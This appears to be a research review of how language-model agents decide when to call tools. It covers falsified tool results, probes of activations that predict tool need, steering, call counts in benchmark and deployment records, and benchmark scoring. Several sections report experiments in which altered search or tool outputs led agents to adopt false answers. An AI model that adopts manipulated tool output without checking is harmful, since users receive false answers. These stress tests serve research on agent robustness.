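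When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned three open text models on search tasks, the training did not reliably reduce how often the models adopted false answers from search results. GRPO that rewarded correct answers under both true and false results lowered the adoption rate for Qwen3-30B from 83.1% to 80.6%, but raised it slightly for the other two models. Supervised fine-tuning on trajectories that included examples of resisting false results raised the rate for GPT-OSS-20B from 68.8% to 78.6%. Direct preference optimization on pairs of resisting and adopting responses lowered the rate for all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points.

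### Checking a suspicious result

Extra tool calls are sometimes useful, because an agent that doubts a result can call the tool again. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and altered at most one tool result in each attempt. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and to 81.5% for Sonnet. When the agents had to reconsider every solution before submitting it, both returned to 100%.

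That recovery may not carry over to harder work. The problems were simple enough to solve without a tool, and an agent could get the true result just by repeating the call. In 11 of the 55 attempts with compulsory reconsideration, the agent repeated the same call, so some of the recoveries may have come from a lucky retry. Agents called an optional checking tool, which consulted a fresh copy of the model, in only seven of 54 attempts with an altered result.

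In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested agents that answer questions about small data tables. They changed what the tools reported but left the tables intact, so an agent could still find the correct answer by inspecting the rows. In one task, the tool gave the right revenue figure but attached it to the wrong store. Across 118 tasks and three agent frameworks, the share of tasks that a GPT model solved fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

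Tao and Yin distinguish agents that adopt a false result without checking from those that check and adopt it anyway. When Tao and Yin also altered later results, some agents ran a relevant check and still gave the false answer. More calls after a bad result can therefore be a sign that the agent noticed a problem, but not that it solved it.

### Whether a call follows from the agent's own findings

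The experiments described so far change what a tool returns. A related experiment changes the findings an agent has written down before a call, to test whether the call's arguments depend on them. This test matters because an agent's reasoning before a call could be sensible and still have no influence on the call.

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns intermediate findings into an answer. In one task, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item on a checklist as true or false, and the points for the true items determine the grade. If three items are worth 2, 3 and 5 points and the model marks only the first two as true, the grade is 5. If a researcher then changes the third item to true, a model that relies on the checklist should give a grade of 10.

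They first tested 12 text models on four such tasks without tools. On three of the tasks, the share of cases in which the answer matched the findings fell by an average of 18 to 23 percentage points when the models also had to match the edited findings. The largest Qwen models often ignored edits to a step-by-step record of a program's execution, apparently because they could work out the program's output directly. Qwen3-32B's answers matched its own record in 66% of cases, but matched both the original and the edited record in only 24%.

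Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass their findings to a tool that applied the rule. The gap mostly fell below three points, but it stayed large for two small models on the grading task, at 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B. A model's tool-call arguments can therefore follow its written findings closely even when its own answers do not.

This is encouraging but limited evidence about agents. The models were prompted to make the call and told what to put in it, so they only had to copy their findings into the right format. The tool's output also counted as the final answer, so the models could not ignore it. And a small gap does not always mean that a model relies on its findings. In the version without tools, Llama-3.2 3B had a gap of zero on a task about tables because its answers never matched its findings, whether or not the findings had been edited.

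Somov and colleagues also fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to prefer answers that followed the edits. On the grading task, Qwen3-8B's share of cases that matched both before and after an edit rose from 52% to 73%. On a fact-checking task, similar training raised its accuracy from 63% to 92%, but the share that matched both before and after an edit went from 31% to 29%. The model reached the right verdict much more often, but it did not rely more on the findings it wrote down.

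## Whether models can tell that a call is needed

Researchers can test whether an agent needs a tool by withholding it and checking whether the agent still succeeds, but the agent has to decide beforehand, usually from the request alone. To find out how well models do this, researchers have compared the calls models make with their measured need for a tool. They have also searched the models' internal activations for information about that need.

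### Calls compared with need

Cheng and colleagues, who count a tool as needed if the model fails even once in ten attempts without it, offered each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic questions and a search tool for TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. Each question falls into one of four groups, shown here for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic:

| | Called the calculator | Answered directly |
|---|---|---|
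| Needed it | 438 | 140 |
| Did not need it | 1,526 | 1,896 |

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the model either called the tool without needing it or needed it and did not call it. For Qwen3-8B, the rate is (1,526 + 140) / 4,000, or 41.7%.

Over four models, the arithmetic rate ranged from 26.5% to 54.0%. The range on TruthfulQA was narrower, at 30.8% to 41.8%. The counts also give the share of questions with a call when the model needed the tool and when it did not:

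| Model and task | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 75.8% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 30.3% | 15.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.8% | 14.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, arithmetic | 25.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 32.1% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 40.2% | 33.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 43.0% | 20.7% | 30.8% |
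| Llama-3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 26.1% | 17.5% | 32.8% |

In six of the eight cases, the models failed to make a needed tool call more often than they made a needless one. Needless calls were more common only for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic and Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA.

The models were somewhat selective. Except for Llama-3.2-3B on arithmetic, they called the tool more often when they needed it. But never calling a tool would have given a lower mismatch rate in seven of the eight cases, because most questions did not need one. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, the mismatch rate from never calling a tool would have been 14.5%.

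The measure gives both errors equal weight, although a missed call is more likely to produce a wrong answer. The rate also depends on the number of tool-free attempts. When Cheng and colleagues raised that number from five to 15, the average share of arithmetic questions counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% to 34.7%.

Cheng and colleagues did not fine-tune these models further, but other papers have studied agents trained to use tools. *AdaVDR* found that 45.4% of the calls its RL-trained video agent made on one benchmark were redundant for that agent. The share fell to 23.8% when training gave more weight to evidence the agent could not recover on its own. *ToolVision* (2026) measured an image-reading model's need for tools after SFT and rewarded successful tool use mainly on questions where tools helped that model.

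### Need, perceived need and benefit

A model can need help and still get none from the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* therefore measures need and benefit separately. Let s₀ be a model's score on a question without the tool and s₁ its score with it, both between 0 and 1. The model needs help if s₀ is below an acceptable level, and the benefit of the tool is s₁ − s₀. If s₀ is 0.4, the tool can add at most 0.6, but it adds nothing if a search returns only irrelevant pages. If s₀ is 1, a call can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

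The researchers define perceived need as the model's answer when they ask whether it needs help. They also interpret each call as a sign that the model expects the tool to be useful. This is a strong assumption, because a model could call a tool out of habit.

The researchers tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. One search task asked for descriptions of 500 people, places and other subjects from real chat logs:

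| Model | Score without search | Score with search every time | Score when the model decides | Questions with a call when the model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.88 |
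| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% | 0.94 |

Llama searched for every question and Mistral for none, so neither adjusted its searching to the question. GPT-5.5 searched for about a third of the questions without improving its score. The last column overstates the score that good judgment about when to search could achieve, because it uses the better of two finished answers, which differ partly by chance.

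Forcing GPT-OSS-120B to search improved 44% of the answers where the model needed help and worsened 32% of those where it had done well without searching. The 32% is partly due to how the answers were grouped, since answers that already score near the maximum can fall but have little room to rise.

The models' replies about whether they needed help did not consistently predict their calls. GPT-OSS-120B mostly searched when it had replied that it needed help, while GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after replying that it didn't need help.

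### Misjudged knowledge or a habit of calling

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* that models make needless tool calls partly because they misjudge what they can do alone. To test this, the researchers had models attempt mathematics problems 1,024 times each without tools, then grouped the problems by success rate. The number of tool calls did not consistently fall as the success rate rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved alone more than 90% of the time, but often made none on problems it almost never solved alone.

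These results show that calls did not follow ability. Models that misjudge their ability could explain this, but so could models that call tools out of habit. The proposed remedy does not separate the two explanations either. Zeng and colleagues used direct preference optimization to make models prefer correct attempts with few calls over attempts with many. In ReTool-32B, which had been trained with RL to use a code interpreter, calls fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by about three points. In Qwen3-8B, which had no such training, calls fell by 22.7% and accuracy rose by one point. Because the preference training directly rewarded making fewer calls, it could have weakened a habit without improving the models' estimates of their own ability.

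The other proposed cause is a reward based only on the outcome. Under RL with this reward, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem on contest mathematics. Zeng and colleagues then continued training with a reward that subtracted 0.05 for each call in a correct attempt. On three benchmarks, the average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and accuracy dropped by 1.1 points.

This is good evidence that the reward affects how often a model calls tools, and that many of the calls were unnecessary. Some of the calls added during RL may still have helped, because the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest was 10.4% before SFT and RL, 40.0% after them, and 35.8% with the penalty for calls.

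Zeng and colleagues also compare general open models with four models trained with RL to use tools. On easy school mathematics problems, the RL-trained models averaged 1.42 calls per problem and the general models 0.86. But one RL-trained model, ReTool-32B, made 3.09, and the other three averaged 0.87, about the same as the general models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that RL for tool use generally makes models call tools more often.

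### Reading need from a model's activations

If a model has information about its need for a tool but does not act on it, its behaviour alone will not reveal the information. A probe might. As a model reads a request, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers record the activations at the last token of the request, before the model has written anything. They label each request 1 if the model failed it without tools and 0 if it succeeded, then fit a simple classifier to predict the label:

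p = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training sets w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. Researchers then feed the probe the activations from a new request and treat a high p as a prediction that the model needs a tool.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* applied this method to six Qwen3 and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights. The researchers trained each probe on 900 tasks and tested it on 2,250 others. They measured AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher p to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to a randomly chosen one that does not. The probes scored 0.89 to 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

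The probes were also more informative than the models' own answers. Qwen3-4B reached 87.1% accuracy with about 0.76 calls per task when the researchers guided its calls by its yes-or-no answers on whether it could manage alone. It reached 90.4% with the same number of calls when they used the probe instead. *To Call or Not to Call* similarly found that, for most models, activations predicted the need for a tool better than the model's replies did. Activations were much worse at predicting the benefit of a call, which also depends on what the tool will return.

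However, a probe may mostly detect how hard a request looks. Many of the hard tasks involved numbers in the trillions or facts about invented places, so a classifier could do well by recognising long numbers and unfamiliar names. To check this, the researchers trained another probe only to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. With nearly equal numbers of calls, Qwen3-4B reached 82.2% accuracy using this probe and 84.8% using the one trained on measured need. Training on measured need therefore seems to help, though the difficulty probe had a third fewer examples, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out reliance on surface cues.

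Cheng and colleagues found stronger signals for arithmetic, where a long expression is visibly harder, than for TruthfulQA, where the wording shows little about how hard a question is. This difference also suggests that surface cues matter.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) provides some evidence that models internally represent more than a request's surface wording. Its probes identified the capabilities that a request called for with 92.5% to 94.8% accuracy in four families of open models, 25 to 38 percentage points better than the models' written classifications. On deceptively worded requests, the probes outperformed classifiers that used only the text, although misleading wording lowered the probes' accuracy too. But the capability labels describe only the request, so they don't show whether a particular model could handle it alone.

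### Acting on the signal

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* uses its probe in a method called Probe&Prefill. The software computes p from the activations. If p is below a threshold, the software begins the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it begins the reply with a sentence saying that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply and can still go against the suggestion.

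With a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced calls by an average of 38% over the six models and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It cut more calls on easy tasks (0.66 per task) than on hard ones (0.24), and accuracy on hard tasks dropped by only 0.8 points. Instructing the models to use tools sparingly cut about as many calls overall but lowered accuracy on hard tasks by 11.1 points. Fine-tuning on examples that reflected the same measured need had not reliably reduced calls.

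The average loss hides large differences between models. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points for Qwen3-4B and by 9.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose by 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B. The probe probably had little to do with that rise, because changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely affected that model's accuracy or its number of calls. Each opening sentence seems to have helped it.

### Whether the model uses the information

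Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool call was needed and another to predict whether the model would make one. Both worked to some extent. In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, most mismatches between need and behavior occurred when the first probe was right but the model did the opposite. They call this a "knowing-doing gap" and conclude that the models' main problem is failing to act on what they know about their limits.

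Cheng and colleagues also used the need probe to force or block calls. On new questions, this reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on TruthfulQA. Both rates are lower than those from never calling, so the activations contain useful information. They do not report whether the models' answers improved.

This evidence doesn't establish that the model knows when it needs a tool. The researchers supplied the correct labels, and the probe learned which activations went with them. The activations must record how long a sum is for the model to read it, so a probe could learn from them that this model tends to fail on long sums, even if nothing in the model connects length with failure. The activations would then contain information that predicts failure, but the model would not know its own limits, so it could not be ignoring that knowledge.

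A better test is to change the signal and see whether the model's decision changes. Cheng and colleagues did this for the call probe by shifting activations in the direction of the probe's weights. This corrected between 66% and 100% of the mistaken decisions, depending on the model, the task and the type of error. They did not run the same kind of test for need, and they acknowledge that their evidence about it is correlational.

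The directions of the two sets of weights were also nearly perpendicular just before the model writes its first token, including in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. This fits the idea that the need for a call has little influence on whether the model makes one. But unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and in the Qwen models the two directions partly agreed in earlier layers.

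### What starts a call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, traced the decision to call in more detail. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept those where the verb determined whether the model called a tool. In Qwen3-8B, they averaged the difference between the two sets of activations at one layer:

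μ = average of (h for "write" − h for "discuss").

Adding μ to the activations for a "discuss" request always triggered a call, and subtracting it from those for a "write" request always prevented one. The researchers had selected pairs that showed a clear contrast, so tests on other material are stronger evidence. In long customer-service conversations from τ²-bench, subtracting μ stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it triggered a call in 70.0% of the turns where the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random change of the same size had almost no effect.

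The experiments suggest that the model calls tools by default when it has a task, and that some requests suppress this. With a full agent prompt and a neutrally worded coding task, the probability of a call was 85%, but verbs such as "discuss" reduced it to 0.4%. The default came mainly from the part of the prompt that shows how to format a call. When Gong and colleagues removed that part, the model almost never called. When they kept only that part, which described no tools, the model almost always started a call, even for "discuss" requests. It did not call in response to empty messages or unrelated questions.

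The researchers broke the activity of four layers into 655,360 features, or small recurring patterns, to find the source of the suppression. Features more active for "discuss" requests contributed about twice as much to the difference as those more active for "write" requests. Switching off the five strongest suppressing features raised the call rate on "discuss" requests from zero to 25.5%. This is causal evidence of suppression, though these five features evidently account for only part of it. Suppression also dominated in the other six models studied, from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

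A default that depends on the prompt's format could explain many superficial calls. But suppressing a call can also be sensible, since a user who wants to discuss a function may not want the agent to act. Gong and colleagues did not measure whether the model needed the tool or whether its calls were correct, so they identified what starts a call but not whether need influences it. They studied existing models and did not fine-tune them for tool use.

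### When the signal is there but the calls are not

A model can also fail to call a tool when a probe indicates that it should. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "Lazy Agent" failure. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the paper's probe separated requests that needed a tool from those that did not with an AUROC of 0.9996, but the model called a tool for only 11.5% of the requests that needed one.

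Besides missing needed calls, the model called a tool for 14.6% of the requests that did not need one, so its calls had almost nothing to do with need. The near-perfect probe score may reflect obvious differences between the two groups of requests, because Wang and colleagues built the groups by filtering public datasets, not by testing what the model could do without tools.

Their remedy, ASA (activation steering adapter), changes the activations once, before the model starts writing. It pushes them towards calling when a probe is confident that the request needs a tool and away from calling when the probe is confident that it does not. They compared it with several forms of fine-tuning, including LoRA:

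| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.5% | 14.6% |
| With ASA | 35.4% | 5.2% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 45.0% | 52.0% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 58.3% | 45.8% |
| QLoRA | 31.5% | 11.9% |

ASA made the model more selective, but it still missed almost two-thirds of the calls it should have made. Ordinary LoRA made the model call tools far more often, largely regardless of whether a call was needed, which is consistent with superficial tool calling.

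The QLoRA result suggests that low-rank adapters do not inherently cause this. The ordinary LoRA runs may have gone badly, since only 22.4% of the rank-16 model's calls had both a valid format and a valid tool name. The test was also small, as the percentages are mostly consistent with 96 requests of each kind. Wang and colleagues did not probe the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether LoRA changed the information in the activations about whether a call is needed, or only the tendency to call.

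## Call counts in benchmark and deployment records

Benchmark reports and company logs often include tool call counts because counting calls is quick and doesn't require access to a model's weights. Withholding tools, altering their results or probing activations takes longer and sometimes requires that access. A high count may come from a thorough agent or from one that is stuck. Most of the evidence on how to interpret these counts comes from text agents, some only prompted to use tools and others trained with SFT, LoRA or RL.

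### Models that search more and score higher

In a benchmark of financial research, more tool calls were associated with better answers. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, 2025) tested 22 models on 537 questions written by finance professionals, such as which region brought Airbnb the most revenue growth from 2022 to 2024. The models could search the web, search US company filings, save web pages and query the saved text. They could seldom answer from memory, because the questions concentrated on documents published from 2024 onwards, after most of the models' training data ended.

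Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most accurate models at 44.3%, averaged 12.1 turns per question. A turn is one reply from the model and can contain several calls. LLaMA 4 Maverick averaged 3.5 turns and 1.7 calls, with 3.1% accuracy. The top model, OpenAI's o3 (46.8%), also made many calls, and Bigeard and colleagues suggest that exploring more improves results.

The argument is convincing for very low call counts. Maverick sometimes searched for filings and answered without opening them, or tried to extract facts from documents that did not exist. The evidence is weaker higher up the ranking, because the models differ in many ways besides persistence. A more capable model may search longer and also understand more of what it finds.

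GPT-4o Mini made the most calls of the four models that Bigeard and colleagues compared in detail, 24.8 per question, but its accuracy was only 10.8%. It also had by far the highest rate of failed calls, and it often kept sending the same kind of request to the filings search despite repeated errors. None of the four averaged more than 12.1 turns, so GPT-4o Mini must have averaged at least two calls per turn, often making further calls before it could react to the first error.

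An agent could make a sensible series of tool calls and still give a wrong answer. On a question about the future contractual obligations of RTX, an aerospace company, OpenAI's o1 used the right tools in the right order but got the answer wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly with a short series of calls.

### When accuracy follows the calls

A comparison between models cannot separate the effect of tool calling from the effects of other differences between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, avoided this problem by giving each of six open models, without fine-tuning, the same questions in five wordings, none of which mentioned tools. One set of 504 multiple-choice questions covered properties of molecules, such as the number of heavy atoms, that the tools could compute exactly.

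Let c be the share of questions on which a model makes at least one call, a₁ its accuracy on those questions and a₀ its accuracy on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then

a₀ + c(a₁ − a₀).

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, called a tool on about half of the molecule questions. It answered almost all of those correctly, and its overall accuracy was 75%. If its accuracy was 98% with a call, it must have been about 52% without one, since 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.75. This gap does not establish that the calls caused the right answers, because the model may have called the tool on easier questions. But when the prompt included the tool's result for every question, Phi-4 scored 98%, so making more calls would have helped it a great deal on this task.

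The count is weak evidence of how well Phi-4 reasons, since the tool did all the chemistry. Call counts also depended heavily on the prompt. The share of questions on which Qwen3-8B made a call varied by 43 percentage points between wordings. Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model tested separately, made a call on at most 3% of questions when the prompt asked for the answer alone, and on at least 61% under each of the other wordings. In the main experiment, the models wrote their calls as lines of plain text. When three of them used their own built-in calling format, they made a call on every molecule question.

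The link between calls and accuracy almost disappeared when the tools returned only intermediate results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how much of the change in the models' relative accuracy between wordings was associated with changes in how often they called tools. The share was 94% for molecules, but 6% for questions about financial tables and 7% for mathematics. On the financial table questions, all six models did worse with tools than with written reasoning, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 55% to 22%.

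The researchers also replaced every tool result with the words "no information". Four models then used all their permitted calls on 17% to 68% of the table questions, depending on the model. Logs of these runs would show the maximum number of calls, although no call had returned anything useful.

### Fewer calls after more thought

Counts can also fall as agents improve. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used variants of GRPO to train text agents with 4 and 7 billion weights that could run code. Some agents wrote little before each call and called often, while others reasoned longer and called less. The strongest agents were in the second group, and over 70% of their calls succeeded, a much higher share than for the agents that called often. A call counted as successful if it executed correctly, whether or not it helped solve the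 problem.

Longer reasoning may not have caused the better results, because the agents also differed in how they were trained. The most successful training recipe allowed larger changes to the model at each update and penalised overlong responses. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 68.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest with this recipe and 40.9% with the baseline. The recipe could have improved the agent's answers and its calling habits separately.

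The reward also included a bonus of 0.1 for each call, up to a limit, which may explain some of the frequent calling. The stronger agents came to make fewer calls despite the bonus, so a penalty on calls cannot explain the decrease.

A low count can also mean that an agent has stopped using its tools. Yu and colleagues applied the same RL to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained to reason at length. The model rarely called the code tool at the start, and its average number of calls fell to about zero during training. SFT on tool-using trajectories before RL made it use the tool, but its final accuracy only matched that of an agent based on an ordinary model.

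Turning reasoning on and off in the same model gives a cleaner comparison. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, did this with two Qwen3.5 text models on 200 tasks involving finance, research projects, supply chains and music. They also trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on 1,000 examples. One version of the training left the written reasoning out of the loss, and the other included it:

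| Model | Attempted calls per task | Failed calls | Tasks with a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning off | 7.11 | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| 4B, reasoning on | 6.37 | 6.1% | 41.0% |
| 9B, reasoning off | 6.80 | 19.6% | 25.0% |
| 9B, reasoning on | 5.52 | 0.07% | 53.5% |
| 9B, LoRA, reasoning left out of the loss | 4.04 | 0.07% | 86.0% |
| 9B, LoRA, reasoning included in the loss | 6.68 | 0.05% | 17.5% |

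Both untrained models made fewer calls with reasoning on, and a larger share of those calls succeeded. Most of the failures with reasoning off were calls to tools that did not exist.

Fewer calls went with more finished answers partly because the test ended each attempt after eight turns. An agent that spent all eight calling tools had none left to answer. Averages close to seven calls suggest that many attempts ended this way, and some might have succeeded with a higher limit.

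Error rates miss the difference between the two LoRA models. Both made almost no invalid calls, but one finished 86.0% of its tasks and the other 17.5%. They had the same base model, examples and adapter rank, so the difference came from whether the training loss included the reasoning. A possible explanation, according to Ouajdi and colleagues, is that a language model wrote the reasoning in the examples to justify calls that had already been made. Training on such text could teach a model to justify calls without teaching it when to stop.

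Even the model that finished 86.0% of its tasks reproduced only 8.3% of the numbers in the reference answers, compared with 6.4% for the other LoRA model. The scoring was strict because it required the numbers to be in the same order as in the reference.

### Opposite trends across models and within one

More calls can go with success when we compare models and with failure when we look at each model's own tasks. Suppose that two invented models attempt equal numbers of easy and hard tasks:

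| Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 calls, 50% solved | 6 calls, 10% solved | 4 calls, 30% solved |
| B | 8 calls, 95% solved | 14 calls, 60% solved | 11 calls, 77.5% solved |

Model B makes 11 calls on average and solves 77.5% of tasks, while model A makes four and solves 30%. Within each model, however, the success rate is lower on tasks with more calls, because hard tasks take more calls and fail more often. The table doesn't show what would happen if the same model made more or fewer calls on the same task, so it doesn't justify advising A to make more calls or B to make fewer.

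The same reversal appears in real records. Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, analysed the trajectories of coding agents on software issues from SWE-bench. The results include step counts and success rates for six models that ran in the same scaffold, SWE-agent. A scaffold is the software around a model that determines its tools and what it sees. A step in these records is roughly one tool call:

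| Model in SWE-agent | Steps per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.1 | 11.7% |
| GPT-4 | 21.4 | 18.0% |
| Claude 3.5 | 32.7 | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.7 | 33.6 | 50.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.1 | 19.8% |
| Claude 4 | 64.8 | 59.0% |

The correlation between steps and success across the six models is about 0.79, but it falls to about 0.49 without Claude 4.

Only Claude 3.5 took more steps on average on the tasks it failed than on those it solved. Oderinwale's results work out to an average of 35.8 steps on failed tasks and 22.6 on solved ones. The failed tasks were probably harder, and an agent that can't find a fault may keep looking until it runs out of steps.

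Claude 3.5 also solved more tasks in a scaffold with fewer steps. It solved 40.7% in Agentless, using 13 steps per task, compared with 23.9% in SWE-agent. Agentless takes the model through a fixed routine of locating the fault, fixing it and checking the fix. The routine determines the number of steps, so the low count is not evidence that the model had better judgment there.

The order of the steps may be more informative than their number. An agent that reads 30 files could have the same call count as one that edits the same file 30 times. In SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 solved 26% of tasks when it avoided long runs of edits and 11% when it made five or more edits in a row. Claude 4's high count came largely from reading, as 60% of its pairs of consecutive actions were two file reads.

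### A student with its teacher's habits

SFT on another model's trajectories can pass on habits of tool use. Oderinwale compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student model based on Qwen2.5-32B and trained on Claude's trajectories. The student used every type of action that Claude used. It also picked up Claude's habit of running a test straight after creating a file, which both agents did far more often than would be typical.

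Oderinwale compared the two agents' overall behaviour by measuring the distance between their mixes of actions, where zero means the mixes are identical. The distance between the Qwen-based student and its Claude teacher was 0.25, about half the typical distance of 0.52 between different generations of the same model family.

The student's behaviour was also narrower. Oderinwale measured the variety of actions by their entropy,

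H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each action. An agent that chooses evenly among eight actions has an entropy of 3 bits, and one that chooses evenly among six has 2.58. The student's entropy was 0.41 bits lower than the teacher's, a reduction of about the same size as going from eight equally common actions to six.

The student's successful runs shared 0.204 of the teacher's tool signatures, and its failed runs shared 0.193. Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could improve success, but a difference of about 0.01 is very weak evidence for this. The student's actions were less varied in successful runs, but those runs may have involved easier tasks that needed fewer kinds of action.

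These results fit the idea that a model can copy the outward pattern of tool use without the judgment behind it. They do not show that the training was useless, because Oderinwale compared the student's successes with its failures and did not compare the student with the same model before training. The student may have learned good habits that it used about equally in successes and failures.

### The query that ran 254 times

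Records from deployed agents raise the same problem. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026), a practitioner's account, describes a trial at Funnel, a company whose internal agent answers questions from business data. The agent's software assigned each new task at random to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or to Claude Opus 4.8.

GLM took 14% longer than Opus to complete its tasks, although it averaged 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus averaged 18.1. GLM made 66% more tool calls, about 19 per task against 11. In two runs, it executed the same successful database query 113 times and 254 times.

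In one of these cases, the tool showed only a 20-row preview of the results. GLM kept sending the same query to get more rows, which could never work. Every call succeeded, so a monitor that looked only for errors would have missed the problem, but a check for repeated identical calls would have caught it almost immediately.

The agent's setup also contributed to the problem. Some of its saved instructions referred to nonexistent database tables and fields, and the tools did not make clear what a successful response meant. Opus worked despite most of these faults, so the choice of model still mattered. According to armincat, GLM now works well on the platform, and the company has since moved to a newer version of GLM.

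Unusual runs can also distort an average. The two repeated queries account for 367 calls, which would explain the whole difference of eight calls per task between the models if GLM had handled only 46 tasks. The account does not give the number of tasks or compare how often the two models answered correctly. The random assignment supports the claim that GLM made more calls under these conditions, but the trial is poor evidence about how well either model reasons.

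### Long call chains as a selling point

Some developers present long chains of calls as a strength. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes an open research agent from the company MiroMind that could take up to 600 turns on a task. The paper uses the term "interactive scaling" for the benefit of more frequent and deeper tool use, and treats it as a third way to improve an agent, alongside a larger model and a longer context.

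RL made a 30-billion-parameter agent's trajectories substantially longer and raised its accuracy by 8 to 10 points on average across four benchmarks. Longer searches may well help on these benchmarks, which include questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. But RL changed the whole model, and Ma and colleagues found that RL can improve image-reading agents' answers even without the tool. A direct test would be to limit the trained agent to the number of calls it made before RL and measure how much of the gain remained.

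The developers acknowledge that some of the added calls contributed little or were redundant, even though they had filtered the RL data to remove successful attempts with redundant retries of the same action.

MiroMind's next report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), puts much less weight on length. It argues that longer trajectories can accumulate errors and that the quality of each step matters more. Its 30-billion-parameter model performed 16.7% better than the previous version on five benchmarks, with about 43% fewer rounds of interaction. The new version had extra training in planning, reasoning and summarising, which may explain both changes.

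The developers also tested a method that prompts the agent to explore alternatives and check its steps as it works. The 295 test questions came from BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and the ordinary agent often failed them. Accuracy rose from 32.1% to 58.5%, while the average number of steps fell from 1,185 to 211.

Much of the original total probably came from failed attempts. On BrowseComp, an agent that reached 300 turns without a valid answer discarded its work and started again, up to five times. An average of 1,185 steps therefore equals about four full attempts. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the developers chose questions on which the ordinary agent had done badly, and that agent might have done better on a second try by chance alone.

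Extra computation still helped despite the reduction in steps. The full system, which also checks the evidence for its final answer, scored 85.9% on BrowseComp with its default computing budget and 88.2% with four times that budget.

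## What benchmark scores measure and miss

Benchmarks mostly score tool use by comparing an agent's calls with reference calls, checking its final answer, or checking that a required step is present, rather than by counting calls. An agent can do well on each of these scores without needing the calls it makes, using their results, or reasoning about them. Almost all the evidence here comes from text models, usually published models that the researchers did not train further.

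### Matching calls to a reference

The best-known benchmark of this kind, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), compares calls by structure (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*). Software turns each call into an abstract syntax tree, which separates the tool's name from the names, types and values of the arguments, and compares these parts with a reference. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method accepts differences in formatting and argument order but is strict about types. The text "20" would therefore fail where a tool requires the number 20.

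*UniACE* (2026) uses a language model to grade calls by rules based on BFCL's. When a question needs several calls, the tested model must make every call in the reference, in any order, and no others. A model that makes an extra call therefore fails the whole question, although the reference determines which calls are extra, as in Laskar and colleagues' reward.

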